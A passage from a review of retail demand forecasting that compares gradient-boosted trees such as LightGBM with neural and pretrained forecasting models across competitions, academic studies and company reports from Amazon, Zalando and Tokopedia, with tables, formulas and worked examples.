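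Most contests also use a single test period. VN1's happened to suit the no-change forecast, and Vandeput concedes that one period always leaves room for luck. A third phase would have reduced the role of luck but made more work for the contestants. For the six Kaggle contests, Bojer and Meldgaard could not test whether differences between teams were significant or try another accuracy measure, because Kaggle had not released the test data. All six also scored only point forecasts, so their results don't show how well the methods forecast upper quantiles.

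The winning systems are often larger than a company would want. *1st Place Solution* (Nelly43, 2023) describes an average of about 140 LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost models that won a 2022 contest on demand for the products of Fossil, a watch and accessories company. A contestant gains from even a small improvement, but a company has to run and repair every model. Rossmann's 5% gain from combining models might justify a few extra ones. But half of the leading solutions in VN1 had fewer than 300 lines of code, although they did not have to cope with late data or changing product codes.

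HEFTCom24 was the competition closest to daily operations. Only 24 of the 66 teams that submitted forecasts completed it. A cable fault limited the wind farm's output, and teams that forecast wind and solar separately adapted more easily than those that predicted the total directly. One team's average loss over three months rose from 29 megawatt-hours to 2.6 billion because it submitted a wildly wrong value for one quantile in one half-hour.

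## Controlled comparisons on retail sales data

In a controlled comparison, one team runs several models on the same sales data and test periods. This removes the differences between contestants that make competition results hard to interpret, but the team decides how much to tune each model and which inputs to give it. In several recent studies, these decisions affected the results as much as the choice of model did.

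### Nine data sets from four retailers

In October 2026, Iyer and Dabbeeru published an unusually broad comparison using M5, the ten busiest Favorita stores, six product categories from Dominick's, and Breakfast at the Frat, a public set of weekly sales of 55 breakfast products in 77 stores. The models forecast 28 days ahead on M5 and Favorita, which have daily data, and eight weeks ahead on the others. Each data set had four to six test periods, all later than the periods used for tuning.

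They tuned two models with the same search procedure. One was LightGBM, which forecast directly from past sales, prices, promotions, the calendar and labels, including the item label. The other was a neural network of their own, a "world model". The term describes models that predict how an environment responds to actions, and here the actions are price changes and promotions. The network condenses an item's recent history in a store into a vector, the state $s_t$, and updates it for each future period with that period's plan $p$:

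$$s_{t+h}=f(p_{t+h},\ s_{t+h-1})$$

From each state it computes a baseline $b$ and a lift $g$, which multiply the item's recent sales level $\ell$:

$$\hat y_{t+h}=\ell\,\exp(b_{t+h}+g_{t+h})$$

The lift is exactly zero when the plan has no price cut or promotion. If an item sells 10 units a week, a baseline of 0 and a lift of 0.7 give a forecast of 20.

The table shows the WRMSSE, averaged over all levels of aggregation and all test periods. Iyer and Dabbeeru did not tune the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT), a neural network they trained on the same data, or Google's pretrained TimesFM. The exponential smoothing column gives the best of several reconciled versions for each data set.

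| Data set | LightGBM | World model | Average of the two | Exponential smoothing | TFT | TimesFM with plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkillers | 0.702 | 0.699 | 0.687 | 0.836 | 0.817 | 0.723 |
| Bottled juice | 0.581 | 0.575 | 0.551 | 0.878 | 0.741 | 0.673 |
| Cheese | 0.532 | 0.502 | 0.477 | 0.742 | 0.600 | 0.612 |
| Frozen meals | 0.338 | 0.357 | 0.332 | 0.549 | 0.457 | 0.476 |
| Soft drinks | 0.680 | 0.705 | 0.650 | 0.617 | 0.815 | 0.770 |
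| Snack crackers | 0.778 | 0.893 | 0.790 | 0.698 | 0.959 | 0.855 |
| Breakfast at the Frat | 0.494 | 0.490 | 0.469 | 0.693 | 0.571 | 0.482 |
| M5 | 0.697 | 0.709 | 0.658 | 0.945 | 1.155 | 0.982 |
| Favorita | 0.448 | 0.428 | 0.403 | 0.570 | 0.901 | 0.501 |

LightGBM beat the world model on four data sets and lost on five, mostly by small margins. It beat exponential smoothing on every data set except soft drinks and snack crackers, where smoothing forecast the large totals better.

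The equal-weight average of the two tuned models was the safest choice. Iyer and Dabbeeru looked at each data set in three ways: totals for stores and above, single items, and sales summed over the whole test period. Of these 27 cases, the average had the lowest error in 22 and never the highest. Averaging helps because the two models make partly different mistakes. If two forecasts have errors of the same typical size $\sigma$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the typical error of their average is

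$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

At the item levels, averaging LightGBM's forecasts with the world model's gave an error about 3% below LightGBM's own over the nine data sets, which is the gain the formula gives for a correlation of 0.88. For single items in single stores, averaging LightGBM with the pretrained model TimesFM did at least as well as averaging it with the world model on four of the nine data sets, so a company could get part of the gain without training a neural network.

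The models differed more when their forecasts were summed over a whole period. On M5, LightGBM's error on 28-day sums was 0.953, compared with 0.598 for the world model. This probably means LightGBM's M5 forecasts were too high or too low for weeks at a time. On five of the six Dominick's categories, LightGBM had the lower error on summed forecasts.

Iyer and Dabbeeru also kept the latest months of eight data sets out of the search and scored the final models on them once. The average was the most accurate on only three, LightGBM on three and the world model on two. On the last 28 days of their M5 data, LightGBM scored 0.551, the average 0.565 and the world model 0.643. They call these days the competition's evaluation period, but their data stop in May 2016, so the days are apparently those of the public leaderboard, and the scores are not comparable with the winning 0.520.

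Iyer and Dabbeeru picked four of the six Dominick's categories because their untuned network had trailed LightGBM badly there, which could have tilted the comparison toward LightGBM. They also gave the network two extra rounds of tuning with no equivalent for LightGBM, which could have tilted it the other way.

### Where LightGBM did better

The overall scores are close, but the models do well on different kinds of items. For each kind, the table shows the number of data sets on which one model was clearly more accurate than the other. Fast sellers are the items that together make up 80% of unit sales, and items with a short history first sold less than 26 weeks before the forecast.

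| Items or periods | LightGBM ahead | World model ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Price cuts in a quarter of periods or more | 6 | 2 |
| Periods with a price cut | 5 | 1 |
| Fast sellers | 6 | 3 |
| Long history | 6 | 3 |
| Slow sellers | 4 | 5 |
| Price never cut | 3 | 5 |
| Short history | 1 | 6 |

Six of the nine data sets come from one chain, so the counts are less independent than they look. LightGBM's leads come from Dominick's and Breakfast at the Frat, while the world model was ahead for most kinds of items on M5 and Favorita.

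LightGBM's weakness on short histories may come partly from its inputs, which included sales only at lags no shorter than the forecast horizon. If the minimum lag was eight weeks for every forecast, its forecast for next week could use only the first three of an item's ten weeks of sales, while the world model could use all ten. Training a separate LightGBM model for each week ahead would let the forecasts for nearer weeks use more recent sales.

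In another test, Iyer and Dabbeeru measured how much each model relies on planned prices, promotions and events. They set all prices to the regular price, switched off all promotions and events in the inputs, and forecast again without retraining. LightGBM's error for single items in single stores rose by 0.006 (less than 1%) on M5, by 0.040 on Favorita, by 0.075 to 0.195 on the Dominick's categories and by 0.233 (about 41%) on Breakfast at the Frat, which records displays and leaflets. A model retrained without these inputs would lose less accuracy, because it could rely more on past sales. Even so, the contrast supports Kolassa's suspicion that Walmart's steady prices hid much of the value of promotion data in M5.

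### Items left out of training

Iyer and Dabbeeru simulated new items on five data sets by leaving a fifth of the items out of training. They then gave the trained models the recent sales of those items and generated forecasts. They ran LightGBM with and without the item label.

The first three columns show how much the error on these items rose compared with training on everything. The last two show LightGBM's error on the same items when training did include them.

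| Data set | Rise, LightGBM with label | Rise, LightGBM without label | Rise, world model | Error if trained on, with label | Error if trained on, without label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.058 | 0.002 | 0.011 | 0.673 | 0.730 |
| Snack crackers | 0.162 | 0.013 | 0.012 | 0.591 | 0.650 |
| Breakfast at the Frat | 0.311 | 0.061 | 0.008 | 0.532 | 0.542 |
| M5 | 0.083 | 0.009 | 0.040 | 0.835 | 0.841 |
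| Favorita | 0.171 | 0.043 | 0.010 | 0.728 | 0.754 |

With the label, LightGBM's forecasts for unseen items totaled 66 to 93% of actual sales, so a store ordering from them would have run short. Without it, they totaled 85 to 105%, but the error on familiar items rose by 1 to 10%. LightGBM therefore needs either separate versions for established and new items, or training rows with the label blanked out at random, which this study did not test.

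Even without the item label, LightGBM was clearly less accurate than the world model on the unseen items in four of the five data sets, by 6 to 12%. On M5 there was no clear difference. The world model also uses the item label, but relies more on the item's recent sales. The unseen items were existing products with a sales record. Iyer and Dabbeeru did not test a product on its first day, when there are no past sales to forecast from.

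Leaving out a fifth of the stores gave a similar but weaker result. The world model clearly outperformed LightGBM on four data sets and matched it on M5.

### What tuning achieved

Each search changed one setting at a time, such as the number of leaves, the learning rate or the loss function. It kept a change only if the average error over three random seeds fell by more than the error varied between seeds. A seed fixes the random choices made in training, such as a network's starting weights. The searches took 1,029 runs and 4,305 hours of computing, and kept 23 changes, 13 of them for LightGBM.

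The largest gain came on Favorita, where LightGBM's error fell from 0.922 to 0.580 after the search required more rows per leaf, switched to a Poisson loss and halved the learning rate. On a later period that Iyer and Dabbeeru had kept out of the search, LightGBM's error was 0.576 with the original settings and 0.573 with the new ones. The search had apparently fixed a failure specific to the earlier periods.

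Across all the changes tested with three seeds, LightGBM's improvement on the search periods had a correlation of only 0.05 with its improvement on the later period, compared with 0.29 for the world model. LightGBM's final settings did worse than its starting settings on the later period for five of the nine data sets. The largest difference was for soft drinks, where the error rose from 0.435 to 0.507. When Iyer and Dabbeeru used M5's settings on Favorita, LightGBM scored 0.450, against 0.448 with settings tuned for Favorita. A company that starts from sensible settings will therefore probably gain little from a long search, and it would be worth testing any gain on a period that the search never used.

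Trees were much easier to test reliably than the world model. On the Dominick's categories, the standard deviation of the world model's error across seeds was 6.3% with one trained copy and 1.8% with an average of five. A 3% improvement to the world model therefore can't be reliably distinguished from seed variation in a single run. The thresholds for keeping a change, which reflect this variation, were 0.002 to 0.010 for LightGBM and 0.004 to 0.034 for the world model.

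More training data helped when it came from the same retailer. On M5, LightGBM's error was 0.844 with one year of history, 0.697 with two and 0.667 with four. A single year contains only one Christmas, which may explain the large drop from one year to two. But training one LightGBM model on M5 and Favorita together raised the M5 error from 0.697 to 0.851. Pooling data from other retailers or product categories reduced LightGBM's error on only one data set, by 0.003.

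### Forecasts for a whole year

Iyer and Dabbeeru also tested 52-week forecasts on M5 and the six Dominick's categories. Each had two test years, which overlapped with the tuning periods.

When both models forecast all 52 weeks at once, LightGBM was more accurate than the world model on five of the seven data sets. The average of the two was the most accurate on five, and LightGBM alone was the most accurate on painkillers and soft drinks. The world model was less accurate on all seven when it forecast 13 weeks, then continued from there using its own forecasts as sales. In another version, the network carried its state forward for the whole year using only the plan. This helped on M5, but on cheese its forecasts reached 1.74 times actual sales and its error was 5.03, compared with 0.707 for LightGBM. A direct tree model cannot drift like this because of the same limit that makes trees lag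 behind a growing series.

Iyer and Dabbeeru then repeated the settings search for the 52-week horizon on the Dominick's categories. The new settings made LightGBM clearly more accurate in 5 comparisons and clearly less accurate in 11.

### How pretrained models use prices and promotions

For a long time, most pretrained forecasting models could use only past sales. In June 2025, Auer, Parthipan and colleagues wrote in *Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting with Covariates via In-Context Learning* that existing models either did not accept covariates or used them poorly. Newer models accept covariates in one of three ways.

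TimesFM 2.5, the version in the comparison above, uses a linear correction. A regression on the covariates $x$ first estimates their effects $\hat\beta$. The pretrained network then forecasts what the regression leaves unexplained, and the two parts add up to the forecast:

$$r_i=y_i-x_i^\top\hat\beta,\qquad \hat y_{t+h}=x_{t+h}^\top\hat\beta+\mathrm{TimesFM}(r_1,\dots,r_t)_h$$

Suppose the regression finds that a promotion adds 8 pots of yoghurt a day. The method subtracts 8 from sales on every past promotion day, and TimesFM uses the adjusted history to forecast 6 pots for Thursday. If Thursday has a promotion, the method adds the 8 back, for a final forecast of 14. Iyer and Dabbeeru fitted one regression for each group of 2,048 series. A plain regression cannot capture that a price cut works better in a leaflet week, which a tree can learn with two splits.

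Other models read the covariates inside the network. *Timestral* (2026), a report on four models that the French company Mistral AI released in October, describes one way to do this. The model cuts the sales series and each covariate into patches of 32 periods and turns every patch into a vector. Attention then passes information along each series and from the covariates to sales, but not from sales to the covariates. For covariates known in advance, such as planned prices, the network also receives patches from the forecast period. It can therefore relate an item's past prices to its sales and apply that pattern to next week's price. Every layer of Amazon's Chronos-2 also exchanges information between series at the same point in time.

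These networks learn to use covariates largely from artificial data. According to *Timestral*, Chronos-2 learned this from artificial series alone, while Mistral's models trained first on artificial series and then on a mixture of artificial and real ones. Artificial series are useful because their designers know exactly how each covariate affects the target.

The third way is to treat forecasting as a table problem. Each combination of item, store and week becomes a row, as it does for LightGBM, and a pretrained table model such as TabPFN predicts the missing sales. TabPFN-TS, a variant for time series, does this using calendar columns to represent time.

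Covariates known in advance appear to help most. *$t_0$* (2026), which introduces another family of pretrained models, tests one model with and without covariates on the fev-bench collection. Adding covariates raised the model's skill score, which measures improvement over a simple forecast, by 6.3 points on tasks where their future values were known and 2.7 points where only past values were available. For a retailer, this suggests that planned prices and promotions are more useful than past footfall.

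### Pretrained models against tuned trees

In the comparison by Iyer and Dabbeeru, the plan reduced TimesFM's error by 10 to 30% on the seven weekly data sets and by 3% on Favorita, but increased it by 2% on M5. With the plan, TimesFM beat LightGBM by 2% on Breakfast at the Frat, but its error was 3 to 41% higher than LightGBM's on the other eight data sets. On M5, its error was also higher than that of exponential smoothing.

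Timestral, which ranks first on three general forecasting benchmarks, did far worse than LightGBM. On painkillers, its error with the plan was 13.9, compared with 0.70 for LightGBM. Iyer and Dabbeeru used the version with 28 million parameters, which is not the largest, and calculated each forecast as the weighted mean of the model's 21 quantiles. On the weekly data, a few extreme upper quantiles dominated this mean. For example, if an item sells five units a week but the top quantile is 1,000 and has a weight of 2%, that quantile alone adds 20 units to the forecast. Using the median would have avoided the problem, so these scores are a weak guide to the model's accuracy. However, a company that used the weighted mean in its ordering system would have had the same trouble.

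Hong, Hwang and Shankar ran a more recent test in *From Forecasting to World Modeling* (November 2026). They forecast the last 16 weeks of sales in two Dominick's categories, each with 60 products in about 80 stores, using prices and promotions. They tuned LightGBM by trying 20 settings on earlier weeks and ran the pretrained models as released. The error is the sum of all absolute errors divided by total sales. The last two columns show how often each model predicted lower sales after a 10% price rise, as it nearly always should.

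| Model | Error, crackers | Error, cereals | Right direction, crackers | Right direction, cereals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, tuned | 38.9% | 36.7% | 92% | 84% |
| Chronos-2 | 36.8% | 49.9% | 83% | 94% |
| TabPFN | 38.3% | 38.0% | 84% | 79% |
| TabICLv2 | 43.7% | 41.3% | 85% | 89% |
| TabFM | 48.4% | 49.4% | 84% | 87% |

LightGBM had the lowest error on cereals and was a close third on crackers. Chronos-2 had the lowest error on crackers, but its error on cereals was more than a third higher than LightGBM's. TabPFN came close to LightGBM on both, although it received a sample of 6,400 of the roughly 11,500 store-weeks. TabFM received only 400 store-weeks.

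LightGBM had a larger handicap because its inputs included no past sales. They were prices, the promotion flag, a seasonal index, the number of households near the store, the week number and labels as integer codes. Chronos-2 received 140 weeks of sales for each item and store. Lag features would probably have improved LightGBM, so the table likely understates what a well-built tree model can do. TabPFN and the other table models also lacked past sales and might have gained as much from them.

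The last two columns matter for retailers that want to choose prices with the help of a forecast. A model can forecast well and still misjudge the effect of a price change. Hong and colleagues explain why with a simple model in which $\beta$ is the true effect of price on sales, both in logarithms. The retailer cuts prices more deeply when it expects strong demand $\xi$, which the data do not record, and $\delta$ measures how strongly it does so. A model trained on such data learns the slope

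$$\beta-\delta\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\xi)}{\mathrm{Var}(\log p)}$$

Suppose a 1% price rise lowers sales by 2%, so that $\beta=-2$. With $\delta=0.3$, a demand variance of 0.1 and a price variance of 0.03, the model learns a slope of −3. This slope is too steep because it includes sales that strong demand would have brought even without the low price. More data of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

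One study tested forecasting models on simulated sales of facial tissues, for which the true response to price was known. Untuned LightGBM had the lowest sales forecast error of all the models that received no extra information about costs. But its error in predicting the response to a 10% price change was 0.092 when discounts followed demand, compared with 0.066 when they did not. Four of the five pretrained models predicted the response better than LightGBM when discounts followed demand. An econometric method that uses cost changes to isolate the effect of price had an error of 0.046, though its sales forecast was somewhat worse. Trees are therefore suitable for forecasting sales under a promotion plan made in the usual way. To decide what the price should be, a retailer needs price experiments or a method that isolates the effect of price.

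Slow sellers raise a separate problem for pretrained models. *When, Not How Much* (Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested how well 12 of them could rank the next 64 days by the chance of a sale, using past sales only. Seven of the models report the median, which for slow sellers is often zero, so a day with a 1% chance of a sale looks the same as a day with 49%. On a scale where 0 is a random order and 1 a perfect one, a simple profile of the item's own history scored 0.043 on M5, and the best pretrained forecast scored 0.056. A small model trained on the internal representations of a pretrained network reached 0.076. The study used five data sets, two of them from shops, and the best models of this kind beat LightGBM trained on the same history on three. So the pretrained networks contain useful information about slow sellers that their standard forecasts discard. However, the test left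 out prices and promotions, which LightGBM usually exploits.

New pretrained models appear faster than comparisons can cover them. Google Research's *TimesFM-3* already describes a successor to TimesFM 2.5 that accepts past and planned covariates directly and was trained on more than a trillion real and artificial time points.

M5, Favorita and Dominick's have been public for years, so pretrained models may have been trained on any of them. This would make a model look better than it would be on a company's private sales. It therefore cannot explain why LightGBM won most of these comparisons, but it weakens the evidence from narrow wins by pretrained models, such as Chronos-2's on crackers. A retailer can avoid the problem by testing on its own recent sales, which the models' developers have not seen.

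### Trees and neural networks at a European retailer

One comparison, *Comparative Analysis of Modern Machine Learning Models for Retail Sales Forecasting* (Hobor, Brčić and colleagues, 2025), uses private data on hygiene products in 446 stores of a large retailer in south-east Europe. The 46,841 daily series had no sales on about two days in three. The inputs included prices, promotions, competitors' past prices and pension payment days. The same study, with the same main result, also appeared in the *Croatian Operational Research Review* (Hobor, Brčić and colleagues, 2026).

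The test covered 26 weeks. The table shows the root mean squared error of the weekly totals for separate models trained on each of 27 product groups and for one model trained on the whole category. For the last column, a neural network first filled in missing values, including missing sales.

| Model | One per group | Whole category | Whole category, gaps filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 4.83 | 5.05 | 6.11 |
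| LightGBM | 4.85 | 4.95 | 7.93 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 7.77 | 14.06 | 7.13 |
| N-HiTS | 12.76 | 13.74 | 7.79 |
| N-BEATS | 13.63 | 13.74 | 7.85 |

XGBoost's error was 38% below that of the best network trained on the original data, the Temporal Fusion Transformer. The gap is much larger than in M5, where a neural network came within 3% of the winner, and the test design probably accounts for part of it. The trees forecast one day at a time, using actual sales up to the day before, while the networks forecast all 182 days at once. Hobor and colleagues also had the networks forecast day by day and report that they did no better or even worse, but give no figures. Since tomorrow is normally easier to forecast than a day five months away, this suggests the networks had not learned to use recent sales properly.

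N-HiTS and N-BEATS, trained on each group, did worse than simply repeating each series' historical mean, which had an error of 12.02. The two networks also have identical figures on all eight measures for the whole category, which looks like a copying error. The study describes only a training and a validation period, so the team may have chosen settings on the same weeks it used for the final scores.

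The error of 4.83 applies to a retailer that places orders every evening for the next day, not to one planning half a year ahead, which cannot yet know the sales of the months in between. Even the retailer ordering daily would probably see larger errors, because the team removed products that were out of stock during the study period, and a retailer cannot know in advance which products those will be.

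The clearest result is that filling gaps in the data made the tree models less accurate. With gaps filled, the error of LightGBM trained on each group rose from 4.85 to 10.76, and XGBoost's from 4.83 to 6.03. In one product group, the filled-in sales had a standard deviation of 0.53 and a maximum of 23, compared with 5.42 and 353 for the real sales. The trees had learned from thousands of artificial days with low sales. LightGBM and XGBoost can handle missing inputs, and rows without a recorded sale can be left out of the training table, so a retailer has little reason to fill the gaps for them.

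## What companies report using

Few companies publish tests as detailed as the one at the south-east European retailer. Most of what is known about live forecasting systems comes from the companies' own research papers, conference talks, engineering blogs and press pages. The table lists the models that seven systems use or used, with the date of the latest report on each system.

| Company | What it forecasts | Main model | Report |
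|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Demand for hundreds of millions of products a day | Pretrained neural network | 2025 |
| Zalando, ordinary weeks | Weekly demand for fashion, 26 weeks ahead | Transformer (a neural network built on attention) | 2026 |
| Zalando, sales events | Daily demand during campaigns | LightGBM | 2026 |
| Lidl | Demand by item and warehouse | LightGBM | 2025 |
| Walmart, United States | Weekly demand by item and store | Boosted trees with a classical model | 2019 |
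| Picnic | Deliveries per distribution hub | Temporal Fusion Transformer | 2026 |
| A large e-commerce platform | Demand four days ahead | Neural network with a language model | 2026 |

### Amazon's random forests

In 2008 Amazon used textbook time-series methods, according to *The history of Amazon's forecasting algorithm* on the company's research site, Amazon Science. These worked for steady products but not for new or highly seasonal ones. The team added a component for seasonal goods such as winter jackets, another for the effect of price cuts, and a third that used past errors to put a range around each forecast. Staff also had to route groups of products to specialised models. The system became very hard to maintain, and its forecast ranges were unreliable.

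Kari Torkkola, a scientist on the team, noticed that products in different categories often behave alike, so earlier launches can help forecast a new laptop's first weeks. Torkkola trained a single random forest on all products, using features such as past sales, category and page views. This model could replace a pipeline that sorts products into clusters and forecasts each new product as a weighted average of similar ones.

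XGBoost and LightGBM did not exist in the early 2010s, so Amazon had to adapt the forest itself. Januschowski and colleagues describe four changes:

- **Missing values.** Each split had an extra branch for rows with a missing value. XGBoost instead sends such rows down one of the two ordinary branches.
- **Sparse attributes.** If most columns are nearly empty, as with a product description turned into thousands of numbers, most of the random columns that a forest tries at each split are useless. Amazon drew columns with more varied values more often.
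- **Sampling near the root.** Sorting the rows to find the best threshold became too slow above about 10 million rows. Amazon used only a small sample of rows for the first splits, where the groups are largest. This made training faster and in most cases also made the forecasts more accurate.
- **Quantiles from pooled leaves.** The forest kept the sales figures of the training rows in each leaf instead of just their average, so it could read quantiles from them.

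The last change needed a correction because a new product with missing values may stop partway down one tree, at a node with 500,000 training rows below it, but reach a leaf with 20 rows in another. Pooling all these rows would let the first tree dominate the forecast, even though its rows are less specific to the product. Amazon therefore drew the same number of rows from every tree. With 100 trees and 50 draws from each, the forecast at the 95% level is the 4,750th smallest of the 5,000 sales figures.

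The result, the Sparse Quantile Random Forest, scaled to millions of products. Its main drawback was that people still had to design the features.

### How neural networks replaced the forest

Amazon first tried to replace the forest in the summers of 2014 and 2015. Torkkola and several interns built feed-forward and recurrent networks, but none beat it. The team then trained a feed-forward network on the quantile (pinball) loss for several horizons at once, and it clearly outperformed the forest.

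The new network beat Amazon's forest using the same hand-made features, so the inputs cannot explain the gain. Amazon Science attributes it to training on the pinball loss, the measure the company used to judge forecasts. Boosted trees can also train on this loss, but Amazon Science does not mention testing them, so it is unclear whether the network would have beaten LightGBM trained on the same loss.

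Amazon Science also reports a 15-fold improvement in accuracy but does not name the measure or the baseline. The figure cannot describe forecast errors for typical single products. If weekly demand follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4, even a perfect forecast of the mean misses by 1.56 units on average, or 39% of average sales. An error 15 times as large would be almost six times average sales. The figure may use another measure or compare the new system with a much older one.

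Amazon then removed the hand-made features. *A Multi-Horizon Quantile Recurrent Forecaster* (2017) introduced networks that extract patterns directly from the sales history and predict all quantiles and horizons together. The version that was most accurate on weekly demand for about 60,000 products used convolutions, which scan the history for recurring shapes. Amazon Science reports that one such design outperformed a dozen older systems on fast-moving products.

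*MQTransformer* (2020) added attention, partly so the model could learn from its own past errors. Its test covered about 2 million products over 52 weeks but compared only neural networks. Amazon Science reported that the company's forecasting team had grown from ten people, none of them scientists, to nearly 200.

In June 2025 Amazon announced a "foundation" model, its term for a large pretrained model, that forecasts demand for hundreds of millions of products a day. The company already used it in the United States, Canada, Mexico and Brazil. Amazon says the model helped improve long-range national forecasts for sales promotions by 10% and regional forecasts for millions of popular products by 20%, but does not name the error measure or the model it replaced.

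Amazon also sells forecasts to other companies. According to the product page for AWS's *demand intelligence*, the product combines several models, including Amazon's own pretrained one, with a choice of method for each situation.

### Zalando uses both kinds of model

Zalando, a German online fashion retailer, has published more useful comparisons than Amazon. It orders much of its stock long before the season and cannot reorder it, so it uses forecasts mainly to set discounts. The model has to predict demand for each article at every discount the company might choose.

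*Deep Learning based Forecasting* (Kunz, Birr and colleagues, 2023) describes the transformer that Zalando has used since 2019. It predicts demand 26 weeks ahead for up to a million articles in 14 countries at 15 discount levels, or about 5.5 billion forecasts per run.

Zalando trains its model on estimated demand, because sales fall short of demand when some sizes sell out. It estimates the missing demand from each size's usual share of an article's sales, which a grocer can't do when a yoghurt sells out. If S, M and L normally account for 70% of an article's sales, and 35 pieces sell in a week when the other sizes are out of stock, estimated total demand is 35/0.7 = 50.

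The transformer also guarantees that a deeper discount never lowers the forecast. Without that rule, a model could learn that deeper discounts reduce demand, because Zalando discounts articles that sell poorly. The rule doesn't set the size of the effect, so the forecast increase from a discount can still be too large or too small.

Zalando's main score weights each article $i$ by its full price $b_i$. For demand $q_i$ and forecast $\hat q_i$ it is:

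$$D=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i b_i(\hat q_i-q_i)^2}{\sum_i b_i\,q_i^2}}$$

Kunz and colleagues compared four methods on one-week forecasts for Germany's largest product category over ten weeks of 2022. On their error measure, a forecast of zero for everything scores exactly 1. Bias is the price-weighted sum of the forecast errors divided by the price-weighted total demand.

| Model | Demand error | Bias | Root mean squared error |
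|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.449 | −5% | 9.59 |
| LightGBM | 0.489 | +30% | 9.74 |
| DeepAR | 0.593 | +9% | 12.44 |
| Last week's demand | 0.603 | +8% | 11.75 |

The transformer's demand error was 8% lower than LightGBM's, although LightGBM trained much faster. LightGBM's 30% bias looks suspicious, because with a squared-error or Tweedie loss its forecasts should add up to roughly the right total on the training data. A sudden fall in demand is unlikely to explain the bias, since repeating last week's demand overshot by only 8%. The loss, the choice of training rows or the features may have been at fault, but Kunz and colleagues do not give LightGBM's settings. A better-prepared tree model might have closed some of the gap.

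Zalando also suggests that a transformer might suit a company of its size because the model's forecasts can improve with more training data. The company trained the transformer on growing shares of its range and always tested it on the same 760,000 or so articles. The transformer needed between 0.2% and 6.6% of the articles to beat a forecast that repeats last week's demand, and for two of the three starting dates its error kept falling steadily as Zalando added more. Zalando did not repeat the test with LightGBM, so the experiment does not show that transformers gain more from extra data than trees do.

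### LightGBM for Zalando's sales events

Sales events take up about 35% of Zalando's year and last 6.2 days on average. A weekly model with weekly updates cannot follow them, so staff used to set discounts with a mix of slow model runs, manual analysis and rules of thumb. Zalando's team describes the replacement in *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (Birr, Huelden and colleagues, 2026). It uses a separate LightGBM model for each country and each day ahead.

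The inputs are the last ten days of sales, stock and page views, the planned discount, the price, the brand, five levels of category, and calendar and event columns. To reduce zeros, the team randomly drops 90% of the articles without a sale in the past ten days. This does not necessarily bias the forecasts, because the filter depends on past sales, which are among the model's inputs, and not on the sales it predicts.

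Birr and colleagues tested the candidates on 212 days between May and December 2024. The value error is the percentage by which the forecast misses a country's total sales value for the day.

| Model | Demand error | Value error | Root mean squared error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.574 | 14% | 3.24 | 7 hours |
| Simple feed-forward network | 0.612 | 15% | 3.02 | 24 hours |
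| TSMixer, a newer neural network | 0.614 | 19% | 3.12 | 18 hours |
| Weekly transformer, split into days | 0.735 | 30% | 4.17 | not given |
| Exponential smoothing with a price effect | 0.743 | 26% | 4.11 | not given |

LightGBM had the lowest error on the company's two main measures. The simple network's root mean squared error, which gives every article the same weight, was 7% lower than LightGBM's. Birr and colleagues tuned LightGBM more than the networks because it trained faster. They considered all three machine-learning models suitable and chose LightGBM for its speed and stability as well as its accuracy. The choice of loss function helped most, with Tweedie for the trees and the negative binomial for the networks.

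The loss function also affected the discounts. Birr and colleagues simulated sales for which they knew the true demand at every discount, and trained one LightGBM model on squared error and another on the Tweedie loss. The two models had almost the same forecast error. When the pricing tool used the squared-error model's forecasts to choose discounts, the predicted sales value was 107% of what perfect forecasts would have earned, but the actual value was 89%. With the Tweedie model, the figures were 92% and 91%. A pricing tool tends to pick the discounts at which a forecast happens to be too high, so errors that seem harmless in a test can lead to poor discounts. Profit during the event was about the same with both models, at 93% and 92% of the ideal.

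Zalando then ran 23 randomised tests in 12 countries in 2023 and 2024. In each test, half of the articles got discounts from the new system and the other half from the old, partly manual process. The team assigned groups of similar articles to the same half so that discounted articles would not take sales from similar ones in the other half.

| Measure | Average effect of the new system | 95% interval |
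|---|---|---|
| Profit contribution | +6.0% | +0.8% to +11.0% |
| Sales value after returns and tax | +2.2% | −0.8% to +5.3% |
| Number of items sold after returns | +0.6% | −3.1% to +4.3% |

These figures are the strongest published evidence from any of the companies, because they come from a randomized comparison on live sales. But the new system changed the forecasts, the objective and the amount of manual work together, so the 6% is the effect of the whole system. A neural network in place of LightGBM might have earned as much.

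Zalando also came closest to going back to trees. It kept its transformer for ordinary weeks and chose LightGBM for a new task with a short horizon, daily updates and many event columns.

### Very sparse sales at Tokopedia

Tokopedia, an Indonesian online marketplace, found that the leading M5 methods did not carry over directly to its data. *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees* (Long, Bui and colleagues, 2023) covers 246,361 daily series from a single department. An online shop can list many more slow-selling products than a physical one. In the 60% of series classed as intermittent, about 96% of days had no sales, compared with 75% for the intermittent series in M5.

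Training time was the main obstacle. Forecasting two quantiles directly for 28 days requires 56 LightGBM models. Training them on a sample of 17,926 series took about 12 days on one machine with 16 processors. If the time grew in proportion to the number of series, training on the whole department would take more than five months.

Long and colleagues therefore trained LightGBM on groups of near-identical products, such as all versions of the iPhone 11, using the last 100 days of sales. They then split each group's forecast $\hat A$ among its products by their past share of sales $\rho_i$, and estimated each product's variance $V_i$ from its history. The mean $\hat L_i$ and the variance determine a negative binomial distribution with parameters $p_i$ and $r_i$:

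$$\hat L_i=\rho_i\,\hat A,\qquad p_i=\frac{\hat L_i}{V_i},\qquad r_i=\hat L_i\,\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Suppose the group is expected to sell 20 phones a day and the green version usually makes up 5% of them, so its mean daily sales are 1. If the variance is 3, then $p=1/3$ and $r=0.5$, and the 90% level is 3 phones. A Poisson distribution with the same mean gives 2, because its variance is only 1.

The next table shows scaled pinball losses for the 10% and 90% quantiles, where lower is better. Its four columns sort products by how often their product group sells and how much the amounts vary. Smooth groups sell on at least three days in four in steady amounts, and erratic groups sell as often but in varying amounts. Intermittent groups sell less often in steady amounts, and lumpy groups sell less often in varying amounts.

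| Method | Smooth | Erratic | Lumpy | Intermittent | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, direct quantiles | 0.196 | 0.207 | 0.203 | 0.174 | 12 days |
| LightGBM on groups, Tweedie loss | 0.215 | 0.227 | 0.215 | 0.180 | 22 minutes |
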